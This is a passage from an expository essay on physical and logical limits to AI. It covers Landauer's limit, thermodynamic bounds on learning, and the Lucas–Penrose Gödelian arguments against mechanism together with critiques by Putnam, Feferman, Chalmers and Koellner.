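Landauer's limit allows an enormous amount of computation. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought at that power. A machine as efficient as a brain could do the work of 50 million brains on 1 gigawatt. The limit would allow a more efficient machine to do much more, because the brain uses more energy than the limit requires.

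The last step also requires a fixed relationship between operations and intelligence, and there isn't one. Searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names takes about 500 million comparisons on average if you read from the top, but only about 30 if you keep halving the list. That is about 17 million times fewer, a gain almost as large as the biggest gap in the table above. No method based on comparing names can reliably use fewer than about 30 comparisons. But nobody knows the minimum number of operations for a task such as designing a better AI system, or how close present methods are to it.

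Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, uses a small example to show that energy use is a poor guide to ability. Three agents see two bits, of which only the first determines the right action. One agent learns only the first bit, another learns only the second, and the third memorises both. If energy is counted at the Landauer limit, the first two agents use the same amount in training, but afterwards the first always acts correctly and the second is right half the time. The third uses 50 per cent more energy than the first, does no better in training, and does much worse when the irrelevant details change. Djordjevic concludes that capability and efficiency need separate measures.

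Some people go further and compare recursive self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine. The classic version would produce more energy than it took in, which is impossible because energy is conserved. The comparison works as an argument only if self-improvement would also create something that physics conserves, and there is no known conservation law for intelligence. Teachers don't lose knowledge by teaching, and evolution produced human brains from much simpler ones. A self-improving AI system also isn't a closed system, because it runs on electricity from outside.

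The closest thing to a conservation law is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data can't add information about the thing the data came from, which limits what a system can learn by thinking alone. For example, an AI system that has only a blurred photograph of a number plate can't recover digits that the photograph doesn't contain.

It doesn't stop a system from making better use of the information it has. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but working out good moves takes a lot of computation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given no information about chess except the rules, played against itself for a few hours and became stronger than the best chess programs of the time.

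### What learning must cost

Several recent papers look for a minimum energy cost of learning. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, consider a system that learns about some unknown feature of its environment from data. They combine the data processing inequality with an earlier result on the thermodynamics of learning, and find that the system can gain at most this many bits:

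> information gained ≤ Q/(kT ln 2)

Q is the heat the system releases. At 300 K, the bound allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The bound holds for a system that reuses a limited memory, so on average it must erase something to make room for what it learns.

Takahashi and Hayashi also describe a system that is given n bits of blank memory. It can use reversible gates to copy n bits of information into them while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided it works slowly enough. The bound applies to this system only if the total includes the heat released when the memory was blanked. They are right to insist on including it for a system that runs indefinitely, although a system with plenty of unused memory could go a long time before it had to blank any.

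The bound is far too low to restrict AI today. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, so filling it with knowledge must release at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of heat. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training Pythia 1B, a language model of about this size, took 7 × 10⁹ joules. Nearly all of that energy went into the calculations needed to find good parameters, which the bound doesn't count. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering, not thermodynamics.

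They also calculate that going from a smaller Pythia model to this one gained about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure isn't directly comparable to the bound, because it depends on the length of the test text. They measured the gain by how much better the larger model compresses a text of a billion tokens, or word fragments, and a text ten times as long would have given ten times as many bits.

Under different assumptions, the minimum energy depends on the amount of data. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) study a computer that fits a straight line through the origin to n data points, keeps the slope and erases the points. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 times the difference, in bits, between the information in the data and the information in the slope. Since the slope is one number, this energy grows almost in proportion to n, however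 little the later points improve the result. They find that, beyond a certain amount of data, the improvement from more points can be worth less than the energy needed to process them.

This minimum depends on erasing the data, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues acknowledge that reversible methods for the same task exist. Assuming erasure is reasonable for today's chips, which constantly overwrite their working memory. Even so, the minimum is tiny. A million data points, each consisting of two 32-bit numbers, contain at most 64 million bits, and erasing them all at 300 K takes about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, the energy a Rubin chip uses for four 4-bit operations.

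Other proposed minimums are harder to apply to AI systems in general. *Learning with springs and sticks* (2025) finds an energy threshold below which a mechanical model made of springs and sticks can't learn from a given dataset, but the threshold is specific to that device. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) derives a minimum for learning in a limited time, measured in a "bookkeeping" form of free energy. Converting it to a minimum number of joules would require a further physical argument.

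## Penrose's argument that mathematical insight is not computable

Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can do something that no computer program can, and he developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His argument gives a reason to expect machines to do worse than people, while Gödel's and Rice's theorems, NP-hardness and Landauer's principle do not.

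Penrose argues against mechanism, the thesis that some computer program could carry out human mathematical reasoning. Most logicians think the argument fails, but as Bishop (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, they don't all agree on where the mistake is.

### Lucas's game against the mechanist

Penrose was following J. R. Lucas, who argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that every machine embodies a formal system. Lucas reasoned that a machine has finitely many parts, so it has only finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions. Somebody could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, and everything the machine can produce as true would then be a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true. Lucas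 argued that a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.

Lucas compares the debate to a game. The mechanist goes first and offers a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind. Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add the sentence as a new axiom, or build in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, but each change produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. To win, the mechanist must name one machine that Lucas can't fault, which Lucas thinks is impossible in principle.

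Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that he only needs a method that beats whichever machine the mechanist picks, because a model of the mind must be one particular machine. He also says he is trying to show that minds differ from machines, not that minds are superior. He grants that a machine might outdo a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he calls the question it can't answer niggling and even trivial. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

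Lucas allows that engineers might one day build something so complex that nobody could explain its behaviour by the behaviour of its parts, and that it might answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say that they had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in the sense he meant.

The weak point in Lucas's argument is that he has to know the machine is consistent before he can claim to see that its Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. People contradict themselves, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that they might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it has no unprovable Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people don't assert everything, and that they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set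 policies", and thought that people could reasonably claim to be consistent apart from these.

### Gödel's more careful conclusion

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture in 1951, ten years before Lucas's paper. Koellner (2018) sets out his reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. It concerns an ideal human mind, which makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. Gödel concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

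- The human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics.
- There are problems of arithmetic that no human mind can ever solve.

The problems he had in mind are about equations whose solutions must be whole numbers.

To prove this, suppose the ideal mind doesn't surpass every machine, and some program lists exactly the statements it can prove. The ideal mind proves only truths, so the program is a sound formal system. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the program never lists. The program never lists the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false. Since the ideal mind can prove only what the program lists, no human could ever settle whether the sentence is true.

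Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner shows how to derive it rigorously from explicit assumptions about proof and truth. These assumptions describe a mind very unlike a real one. For example, it knows every truth of elementary logic, most of which have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

Gödel did not conclude, as Lucas later did, that his theorems show the mind is not a machine. The theorems don't rule out a program that produces everything people can prove. They imply only that people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is true. If they knew that, they would also know that the program was consistent, which the program itself couldn't prove. If such a program existed, the human mind would be a machine that couldn't fully understand its own workings, and Gödel added that people would mistake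 this inability for unlimited powers.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as the concept of truth.

### The first argument

Penrose (1996) recalls that his views were close to those of AI's supporters until he attended a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53. He had worried that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. Gödel's theorem seemed to him to show the opposite, because it gives people a way to go beyond any set of rules they trust.

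In *Shadows of the Mind* he bases the argument on the halting problem. Lucas had used Gödel's theorem, although Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, acknowledges that Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. Penrose starts with a numbered list of all the programs that take a whole number as input. His argument then goes as follows, with a dagger (†) marking each premise that a critic could deny:

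1. Suppose that a program, A, contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers, q and n, A examines program q running on input n. If A establishes that this computation never stops, A itself stops. Otherwise A may run for ever.
2. † A is sound. Whenever it stops, the computation it was examining really does run for ever.
3. † Mathematicians can know what A is and know that it is sound.
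4. Now give A the same number, n, twice, so that it examines program n running on input n. This task needs only one input, so a program for it is already on the list. Call that program's number k.
5. Program k running on input k is therefore A examining program k running on input k. In other words, the computation is examining itself.
6. If this computation stopped, it would thereby certify that it never stops, and A would be wrong. Since A is sound, the computation never stops.
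7. A can't certify this, because A certifies things only by stopping.
8. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning, so they know that the computation never stops.
9. They know something that A can't establish, so A doesn't contain all their methods.

Unlike the perfect checker in Turing's proof, A doesn't have to settle every case. It only has to be right whenever it stops.

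Suppose, for example, that A runs a computation step by step, records every state, and stops if any state occurs twice. A computation that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop for ever, so A is sound, provided it keeps running whenever the computation it examines finishes. When A examines itself, it follows a copy of itself whose record only gets longer, so no state occurs twice and A never stops. Anyone who understands the program can see this, but the program can't certify it. A programmer could add a rule for this case, but the new program would have a different number on the list and would fail when it examined itself.

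### From "knowably sound" to "no algorithm"

Penrose's conclusion, which he labelled G, is that when mathematicians work out what is true, they are not using a "knowably sound algorithm". This is weaker than the claim that they use no algorithm at all. Penrose acknowledges that it leaves a mechanist with several possibilities:

- Mathematicians use an unsound algorithm.
- They use a sound algorithm, but it is one that nobody could ever know.
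- People could know the algorithm, but couldn't know that it is the one mathematicians use.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) explains why the first argument doesn't threaten AI unless Penrose can exclude these possibilities. If human reasoning were a sound formal system, Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect that people couldn't establish its soundness. This wouldn't be surprising, since the system might be as complicated as the brain. Up to this point, Penrose has only reached the conclusion Gödel reached in 1951.

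Penrose then argues that an unknowable algorithm is implausible. Mathematicians don't think they are following obscure rules that they could never understand. They convince each other by breaking a proof into steps that anyone with the right training can check. If they are right about how they work, all their procedures ought to be knowable.

Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced such an algorithm. It would have to establish truths that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove, because people can apply Gödel's procedure to those axioms. That ability wouldn't have helped our remote ancestors survive. He thinks that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. He grants that a sound yet unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but considers it very far-fetched.

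### The second argument

Chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro describes it as designed to meet the standard objections to the original. Penrose presents it partly as a conversation between an engineer and a robot mathematician. Moravec (1995) says in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* that this conversation summarises about 200 pages of the book. Chalmers found the argument more novel and more challenging than the first, and regretted that most commentators had missed it.

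In this argument, "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". Penrose considers only what F proves about one kind of statement, that a particular program never halts. Every Gödel sentence can be put in this form. Daggers again mark the premises that a critic could deny:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. † I know that my methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound.
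3. † Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". If I am F, this assumption is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove this sentence.
6. † F′ captures everything I can establish on the assumption that I am F. I have just established, on that assumption, that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. So F′ can prove it.
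7. F′ both can and can't prove the sentence, which is a contradiction. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

The second argument has the advantage that nobody has to inspect F. Suppose F were a simulation of a mathematician's whole brain, with billions of lines of code. She could never check that much code for soundness, so she couldn't use the first argument. In the second, she only has to trust her own proofs, because if the simulation reproduces exactly the results she can prove, it must be as reliable as she is.

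The marked premises can fail in different ways. People's methods of proof might be sound without anyone being able to know it. A formal system might not be able to express "I am F", because this is a statement about everything that people could ever prove. The reasoning that leads to the Gödel sentence of F′ uses ideas such as soundness and truth, so a critic could deny that F′ can reproduce it.

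How much the argument would prove depends on what it assumes. Chalmers thinks it must assume that I *know* that I am the formal system F, in which case it would show only that people can't know which formal system they are. Even this would be remarkable, because it would mean that scientists studying the brain could never discover that it runs a particular program. Penrose replies that he assumes only that I *am* F, whether or not I know it. He concludes that people are not any formal system that they could know.

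### Mistakes, evolved programs and chance

One objection to both arguments is that mathematicians make mistakes, so their methods aren't sound. Penrose answers that he is concerned with what people can establish in principle, and that mistakes are correctable. For example, mathematicians found an error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem after eleven years, and Kempe's ideas became an important part of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose thinks it would be reckless to claim that mathematical reasoning is unsound at its foundations, because nearly all detailed science depends on it.

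Penrose has a more technical answer for robots. His argument uses only finitely many of the statements the robots would assert with complete confidence. A mechanist who appeals to mistakes therefore has to explain why no computable procedure could remove all the mistakes from a finite set. He thinks such a failure would require something like a "conspiracy".

Another objection is that a program could do mathematics without anyone understanding how. Engineers might train neural networks, or let programs compete and evolve, until they produced robots too complicated for anyone to understand. Penrose accepts this, but points out that the engineers would still know the procedure that produced the robots. In principle, a program could follow that procedure and list everything the resulting robots would firmly assert about programs that never halt, and such a list amounts to a formal system. The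 robots could study the procedure too, and apply the second argument to themselves. Penrose concludes that no such procedure could produce a robot that really understood mathematics. His description fits today's AI systems quite well, since developers know how they trained a model but often can't explain how it reaches an answer.

Lucas and Penrose both argue that a source of random numbers wouldn't exempt a machine from the argument. Lucas had already argued that a theorem-proving machine may choose at random only between valid steps, such as which theorem to prove next, so everything it might prove still belongs to one formal system. Penrose considers every way the random events could turn out for his robots, and an ordinary program can work through all of these.

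The robot in the *Shadows of the Mind* conversation can't escape the contradiction either. It decides that God must have put a divine algorithm into it through the supposedly random parts of its construction, and goes mad.

### From mathematics to artificial intelligence

Penrose thinks mathematicians use the same general capacity for understanding that people use outside mathematics. If this capacity isn't computable, no program can give it to a computer. A computer could still produce answers that look as if they came from someone who understands, much as a pocket calculator gives correct sums without understanding numbers. Bishop, who is sympathetic to the argument, writes that AI systems "cannot understand anything at all", though he also relies on other arguments.

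According to Chalmers, Penrose distinguishes four views about computation and conscious awareness. One is that a computer could simulate everything a brain does and still have no awareness. Penrose holds a stronger view, that a computer can't even simulate the brain's activity properly, because that activity depends on physics that isn't computable. According to Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, Penrose thinks a computer can't properly simulate even the outward effects of understanding.

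Penrose therefore expects that careful enough questioning would eventually expose most computers that lacked understanding. They couldn't pass by storing answers, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast with length. If an examiner chose between ten questions at each turn, twenty turns would allow 10²⁰ conversations. In 1996 he also didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently and intelligently as the one in his book. Language models now do, so if they lack understanding, showing that will take a harder test than ordinary conversation.

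## The replies of Putnam, Feferman and later critics

In 1960, a year before Lucas published his argument, Hilary Putnam objected to a similar one by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's proof shows that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Anyone who follows the proof knows this conditional, but the system can prove it too, so knowing it gives the person no advantage over the system.

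The person knows that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. The system can't prove its own consistency, and often the person can't either.

People know that some systems are consistent, such as Peano arithmetic, but Lucas needs them to know it for whatever system the mechanist proposes. Koellner shows how demanding this is by adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain mechanical check. If it were false, some number would fail, and Peano arithmetic could prove this by calculation, so the larger system would be inconsistent. If it is true, adding it creates no contradiction. The larger system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

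When Koellner wrote this in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could vouch for the system, even though its description fits on a page. The November 2026 proof settled this case, but any unsolved problem of the same form could take its place.

Lucas could reply that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time would eventually settle all such problems. Koellner answers that somebody who knew whether each system was consistent would know every truth of the form "this program never halts", and no program can list all of those truths. Anyone who assumes that people could know them is therefore assuming from the start that people are not programs.

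Feferman's *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* examines Lucas's other answers. Lucas agreed that a machine couldn't establish its own consistency, but he thought that a mind could properly assert its own, because minds are self-conscious. This helps only if the mind is not a machine, which is what he was trying to prove. In 1996 he argued that a mechanist who offers a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, and that Lucas can take the mechanist's word for it.

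Feferman replies that the mechanist can refuse, because the evidence for mechanism might be empirical. Gödel had allowed for this in a footnote to his 1951 lecture, where he called it conceivable that brain scientists would one day establish with empirical certainty that the brain is a Turing machine, and even identify the part that does mathematics. Such evidence could be overwhelming without proving mathematically that the machine is consistent.

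A machine could also use outside evidence. Chalmers points out that a formal system could, without contradiction, learn from an outside source that it is consistent and conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem only prevents the system from reaching this conclusion with its own resources.

### A program as long as a telephone book

Penrose knew about Putnam's objection and made a weaker claim than Lucas: that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that anyone could know to be sound. Putnam reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* for the New York Times in 1994 and published a version in a mathematical journal the next year. In that version, Putnam (1995), *Shadows of the mind*, accepts Penrose's claim if "know" means knowing with no chance of error, but denies that it rules out a program with full human mathematical ability.

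A program that simulated an ideal mathematician's brain might have millions or billions of lines. Putnam imagines it printed in a book the size of the New York telephone directory. Mathematicians could read the book and still not know whether the program would produce only correct proofs. Even if the program generated exactly the rules of reasoning that mathematicians accept, and they could see that each rule was sound when they met it, they couldn't see from the code that the program would never generate an unsound one.

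Putnam argues that Penrose overlooked programs like the telephone-book one, which people could write down but not understand. Penrose had considered programs "simple enough to appreciate in a perfectly conscious way", and doubted that one of these could match mathematicians without their being able to see that it was sound. He had also considered programs too complicated for anyone to write down, but dismissed them because engineers could never build an artificial intelligence that way. Putnam replies that what engineers can build is irrelevant to whether a program could simulate the brain in principle.

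Penrose had also argued that mathematicians wouldn't rely on a rule of reasoning they found "essentially dubious". But anyone can turn the telephone-book program into a formal system with the rule "run this program, and accept whatever it outputs as a theorem". People couldn't confirm that this rule is sound, because the program is too long to understand, but that doesn't make the rule dubious. Chalmers similarly points out that any program simulating the brain has an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program itself.

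Penrose first answered in a letter to the New York Times in January 1995. Putnam took Penrose to be placing the telephone-book program among those too complicated to know. He replied that Penrose had explicitly limited that category to programs that nobody could write down.

Penrose gave a fuller answer in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996), his reply to nine commentators in the journal *Psyche*. He agreed that a program simulating a mathematician would be almost unimaginably complicated, and said this was why his case didn't rely on anyone understanding it. His argument concerned the principles of proof that mathematicians share, not any individual's "personal algorithm". He argued that if those principles did come from an unfathomable program, people could instead study the process that had produced it.

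This only partly answers Putnam. Knowing how a program was made can give people an exact description of it, but it doesn't show that the program is sound. Koellner's system with the Riemann hypothesis had a very short description, yet nobody could confirm that it was sound. The appeal to shared principles has the same problem. Mathematicians can check each new principle when somebody proposes it, without knowing in advance that every principle they will ever accept is sound.

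To close the gap, Penrose bases his second argument on the assumption that his robots trust their own reasoning and extend that trust to the process that made them. Putnam's objection therefore succeeds against the first argument, and the case against mechanism depends on the second.

### Feferman's corrections

Solomon Feferman, who had extended Turing's work on sequences of ever stronger systems, checked the logic of *Shadows of the Mind* page by page in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* (1995) and found several mistakes. Some involve omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency that Gödel originally used for half of his first theorem. A system is omega-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property.

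- Penrose used "sound" in two senses. In one, a sound system never wrongly proves that a program runs forever, which for systems with enough arithmetic is equivalent to consistency. In the other, everything it proves about arithmetic is true.
- He wrote that a system's omega-consistency can be stated in the form "this program never halts". The statement is more complicated than that.
- He credited Rosser with Gödel's second theorem.
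- He credited Feferman with a result of Turing's about adding consistency statements repeatedly.
- He wrote that a consistent system always stays consistent if somebody adds either its Gödel sentence or the negation of that sentence. Adding the negation is safe, but adding the Gödel sentence may not be.

A counterexample to the last claim is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't disprove the axiom. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that the whole system is consistent. This claim implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the added axiom, so the system disproves its own Gödel sentence.

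All of these mistakes can be repaired. Feferman called omega-consistency a red herring, because Penrose's argument needs only consistency. The mistake about adding Gödel sentences doesn't matter where Penrose assumes a system is sound, because the Gödel sentence is then true and safe to add. Feferman concluded that the errors didn't by themselves undermine Penrose's case, though he thought their number should make readers wary.

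In his reply, Penrose accepted all the technical corrections. He said he had mistakenly thought the sentence in Gödel's first theorem was equivalent to the system's omega-consistency. Later printings of the book use consistency instead. He regretted that Feferman had not assessed the detailed arguments of Chapter 3, which include the second argument. The complaint was reasonable, because correcting the logic of Chapter 2 barely affects the second argument.

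### How mathematicians work

Feferman's main objection was that a formal system is a poor model of mathematical thinking. To find out whether a statement is provable, the model would generate every proof in turn until one ended with the statement. Feferman thought it "ridiculous" to suppose that mathematicians do anything like this. They find proofs through rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, and a machine could check a proof only after they have found it.

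Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, and he agreed with Penrose that mathematics requires understanding, which he thought machines couldn't have. But he argued that Gödel's theorem did nothing to support this view.

The objection doesn't fully answer Penrose's argument, which depends only on the set of statements that mathematicians could prove, however they find the proofs. Feferman himself acknowledged that any machine that produces theorems is equivalent to a formal system in this sense. He also contrasted mathematicians with only one kind of program, the kind that works through all possible proofs in order. The AI systems that have recently proved famous conjectures don't work that way either.

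The objection does show that the set of provable statements would reveal little about the mind. In his later paper, Feferman compares it with the study of language. Linguists want to know how people form correct sentences, and a list of all the correct sentences wouldn't tell them. Similarly, a program could list every theorem that people can prove without working anything like a mathematician.

It is also unclear whose theorems should be on the list, a problem Feferman credits Shapiro with raising in 1998. No mathematician lives long enough to prove infinitely many theorems, and humanity will probably die out too. The list must therefore contain what people could prove in principle. Feferman notes that this would include statements too long for any real person to read.

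Putnam thought this idealisation replaced a question about how the brain works with one about what mathematics should be like. Finding the program that an ideal mathematician would follow would answer only the second question. If no program captured that ideal, physicists would have nothing to explain.

Penrose and Feferman also disagreed about how people come to trust a formal system. Penrose emphasised understanding what its axioms are about and seeing that they are true. For set theory, this means believing in a definite world of infinite sets, which Feferman found highly problematic. He pointed out that logicians can sometimes justify a system another way, by proving that it is consistent if a more trustworthy system is. He also thought that all the mathematics used in science could be done in a system that logicians can justify from Peano arithmetic. Penrose answered that his argument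 needs only statements that a program never halts. These are definitely true or false whatever one thinks about infinite sets, so doubts about set theory don't undermine the argument.

### Systems with an open vocabulary

Feferman later proposed a compromise between mechanism and its critics. He objected to the assumption that a formal system has a fixed vocabulary, because mathematicians keep introducing new concepts. Their general rules apply to the new concepts as well as the old ones.

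Induction, for example, is the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Mathematicians apply this rule to any property they understand, but in Peano arithmetic it covers only properties that can be expressed in the system's own symbols.

This difference can decide whether a proof of consistency is possible. Suppose we add the concept of a true sentence of arithmetic to Peano arithmetic, along with the usual rules for it, such as "'A and B' is true exactly when A is true and B is true". If induction also covers the new concept, we can prove that the axioms are true and that each step of a proof leads from truths to truths. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not a theorem, so Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency in its original vocabulary.

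Feferman suggests that mathematical thought may follow a finite number of rules that stay the same while the vocabulary grows. The mind would be mechanical in the sense that the rules completely constrain it. It would also be partly free, since the rules wouldn't determine which concepts mathematicians introduce.

He calls the idea rather speculative. Gödel's theorems don't refute it, and it describes mathematical practice better than a fixed system does. But it doesn't explain where new concepts come from. If a program could produce them too, the result would be mechanism in the ordinary sense.

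### Knowing that one is sound

Penrose's second argument assumes that a formal system F captures everything a person can prove, and that the person knows their own methods of proof are sound. Penrose derives a contradiction and concludes that the person is not F. Chalmers argues that Penrose rejects the wrong assumption, because the assumption that one knows one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Chalmers credits Daryl McCullough with suggesting the central argument, which adapts a theorem of Löb's.

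The argument concerns any reasoner, which may be a person, a program or something else. "Believes" here means "can assert with complete certainty". Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If the reasoner believes something, it also believes that it believes it.
2. The reasoner knows that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple logical step.
3. The reasoner knows that the first assumption is true of it.
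4. The reasoner believes that it never believes a contradiction.

If the reasoner knows enough arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a sentence, N, that is true exactly when the reasoner doesn't believe N. The reasoner can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose I believed N. Then I would believe that I believe N.
2. N implies that I don't believe N, so I would also believe that I don't believe N. I would therefore believe a contradiction.
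3. I never believe a contradiction, so I don't believe N.
4. N is true exactly when I don't believe it, so N is true.

The reasoner has now proved N, so it believes N. By its own first two steps, it believes a contradiction.

This argument does not assume that the reasoner is a program. It is essentially the proof of Gödel's second theorem, with "believes" in place of "proves". Chalmers considers the first three assumptions unproblematic and rejects the fourth. He concludes that people may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction is not evidence against mechanism.

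Penrose replied that this conclusion was far too drastic, and that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits what it makes assertions about. He imagined a reasoner that announces only whether particular programs run forever, and is always right. It may privately be certain that all its announcements are true. The sentence in Chalmers's argument isn't about whether a particular program halts, so the reasoner never has to announce a verdict on it, and no contradiction follows.

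He is right that self-trust isn't always contradictory. However, his example is not a program, as he says himself, so it doesn't show that a program could have the self-trust his argument needs. The second argument also seems to need more than the restriction allows. Its crucial step is the belief "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true", where F′ is F with the added assumption "I am F". This assumption is about everything people could ever prove, not about whether a particular program halts. The reasoner has to trust its own conclusions about these wider claims, and the restriction doesn't show that it can do so safely.

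### Putting the second argument into a formal theory

Logicians have examined whether any precise version of the second argument works. The main difficulty is that the argument uses an unrestricted concept of truth, which allows the sentence "this sentence is not true". That sentence is true if it is false and false if it is true.

Shapiro found that Penrose's second argument seems to need unrestricted concepts of both truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting them either invalidate the reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström also criticised the argument in papers of 2001 and 2006. Stern proved in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. He also found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound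 argument against mechanism, but he considered that argument intuitively implausible.

Koellner's results give the clearest picture of what is possible. His first paper uses a theory about three things: what a formal system proves, what an ideal human mind can prove, and what is true. The theory is generous to Penrose. It assumes that the ideal mind proves only truths, and that it knows, for each statement, that if it can prove the statement then the statement is true. It avoids Chalmers's contradiction because its language can't express the sentence N. Koellner then compares three versions of mechanism:

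| Version of mechanism | Consistent with the theory? |
|---|---|
| Some program lists exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Yes |
| The ideal mind knows that some program does this | Yes |
| There is a particular program that the ideal mind knows does this | No |

William Reinhardt proved the first and third results, and Timothy Carlson proved the second in 2000. The last two versions are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the ideal mind could know that it is a program without knowing which one. Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that the mind is a program it can't identify in a 1967 reply to Lucas, and Gödel had raised it before him. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have gone wrong by confusing these versions.

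These results concern the earlier arguments by Lucas and Penrose. Penrose's second argument needs a theory that can apply truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, provides a natural theory of this kind, DTK, and shows that the argument is invalid in it.

DTK proves Gödel's 1951 conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems of arithmetic are unsolvable for any human mind. It can neither prove nor refute either alternative individually, even under stronger assumptions about what the ideal mind can prove. Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

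DTK handles the paradoxes about truth, but it doesn't give the proof against mechanism that Gödel expected from solving them. Koellner's work is strong evidence that the principles Penrose relies on can't settle whether mechanism is true. It doesn't show that mechanism is true, and someone might still find new principles that settle the question.

### Writing a Gödel sentence and knowing that it is true

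A small example shows how little it takes to produce Gödel sentences. Suppose a programmer writes a program called Writer. Given the code of any program that lists a formal system's theorems, Writer inserts the code into a fixed template and outputs the system's Gödel sentence. It also outputs a proof that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Someone gives it three systems:

| System | Is it consistent? | Is its Gödel sentence true? |
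|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic with the axiom 0 = 1 | No | No |
| The output of a 10-million-line program | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

Writer works equally well in all three cases. The second sentence is false because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is true only if the system can't prove it.

Suppose somebody asks a mathematician for the Gödel sentence of the 10-million-line program. Reading the code would take her nine and a half years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, but she can copy it into the template without reading it, as Writer does. She then has the same sentence as Writer and the same proof of the conditional. Her sentence is false if a mistake in the code lets the system prove a contradiction, so she doesn't know whether it is true until she has ruled that out.

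The mathematician does better than the program Writer with Peano arithmetic, because she knows that it is consistent and can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. Writer can't, because it contains only a template and a way of proving conditionals. But a different program could start from the axioms of set theory, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and assert the same Gödel sentence. Both the mathematician and this second program rely on reasons from outside Peano arithmetic.

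Lucas might say that the mechanist must promise that the 10-million-line program is consistent. With that promise, the mathematician could accept the program's Gödel sentence as true. Writer could too, if somebody added a rule to assert the Gödel sentence of any system promised to be consistent.

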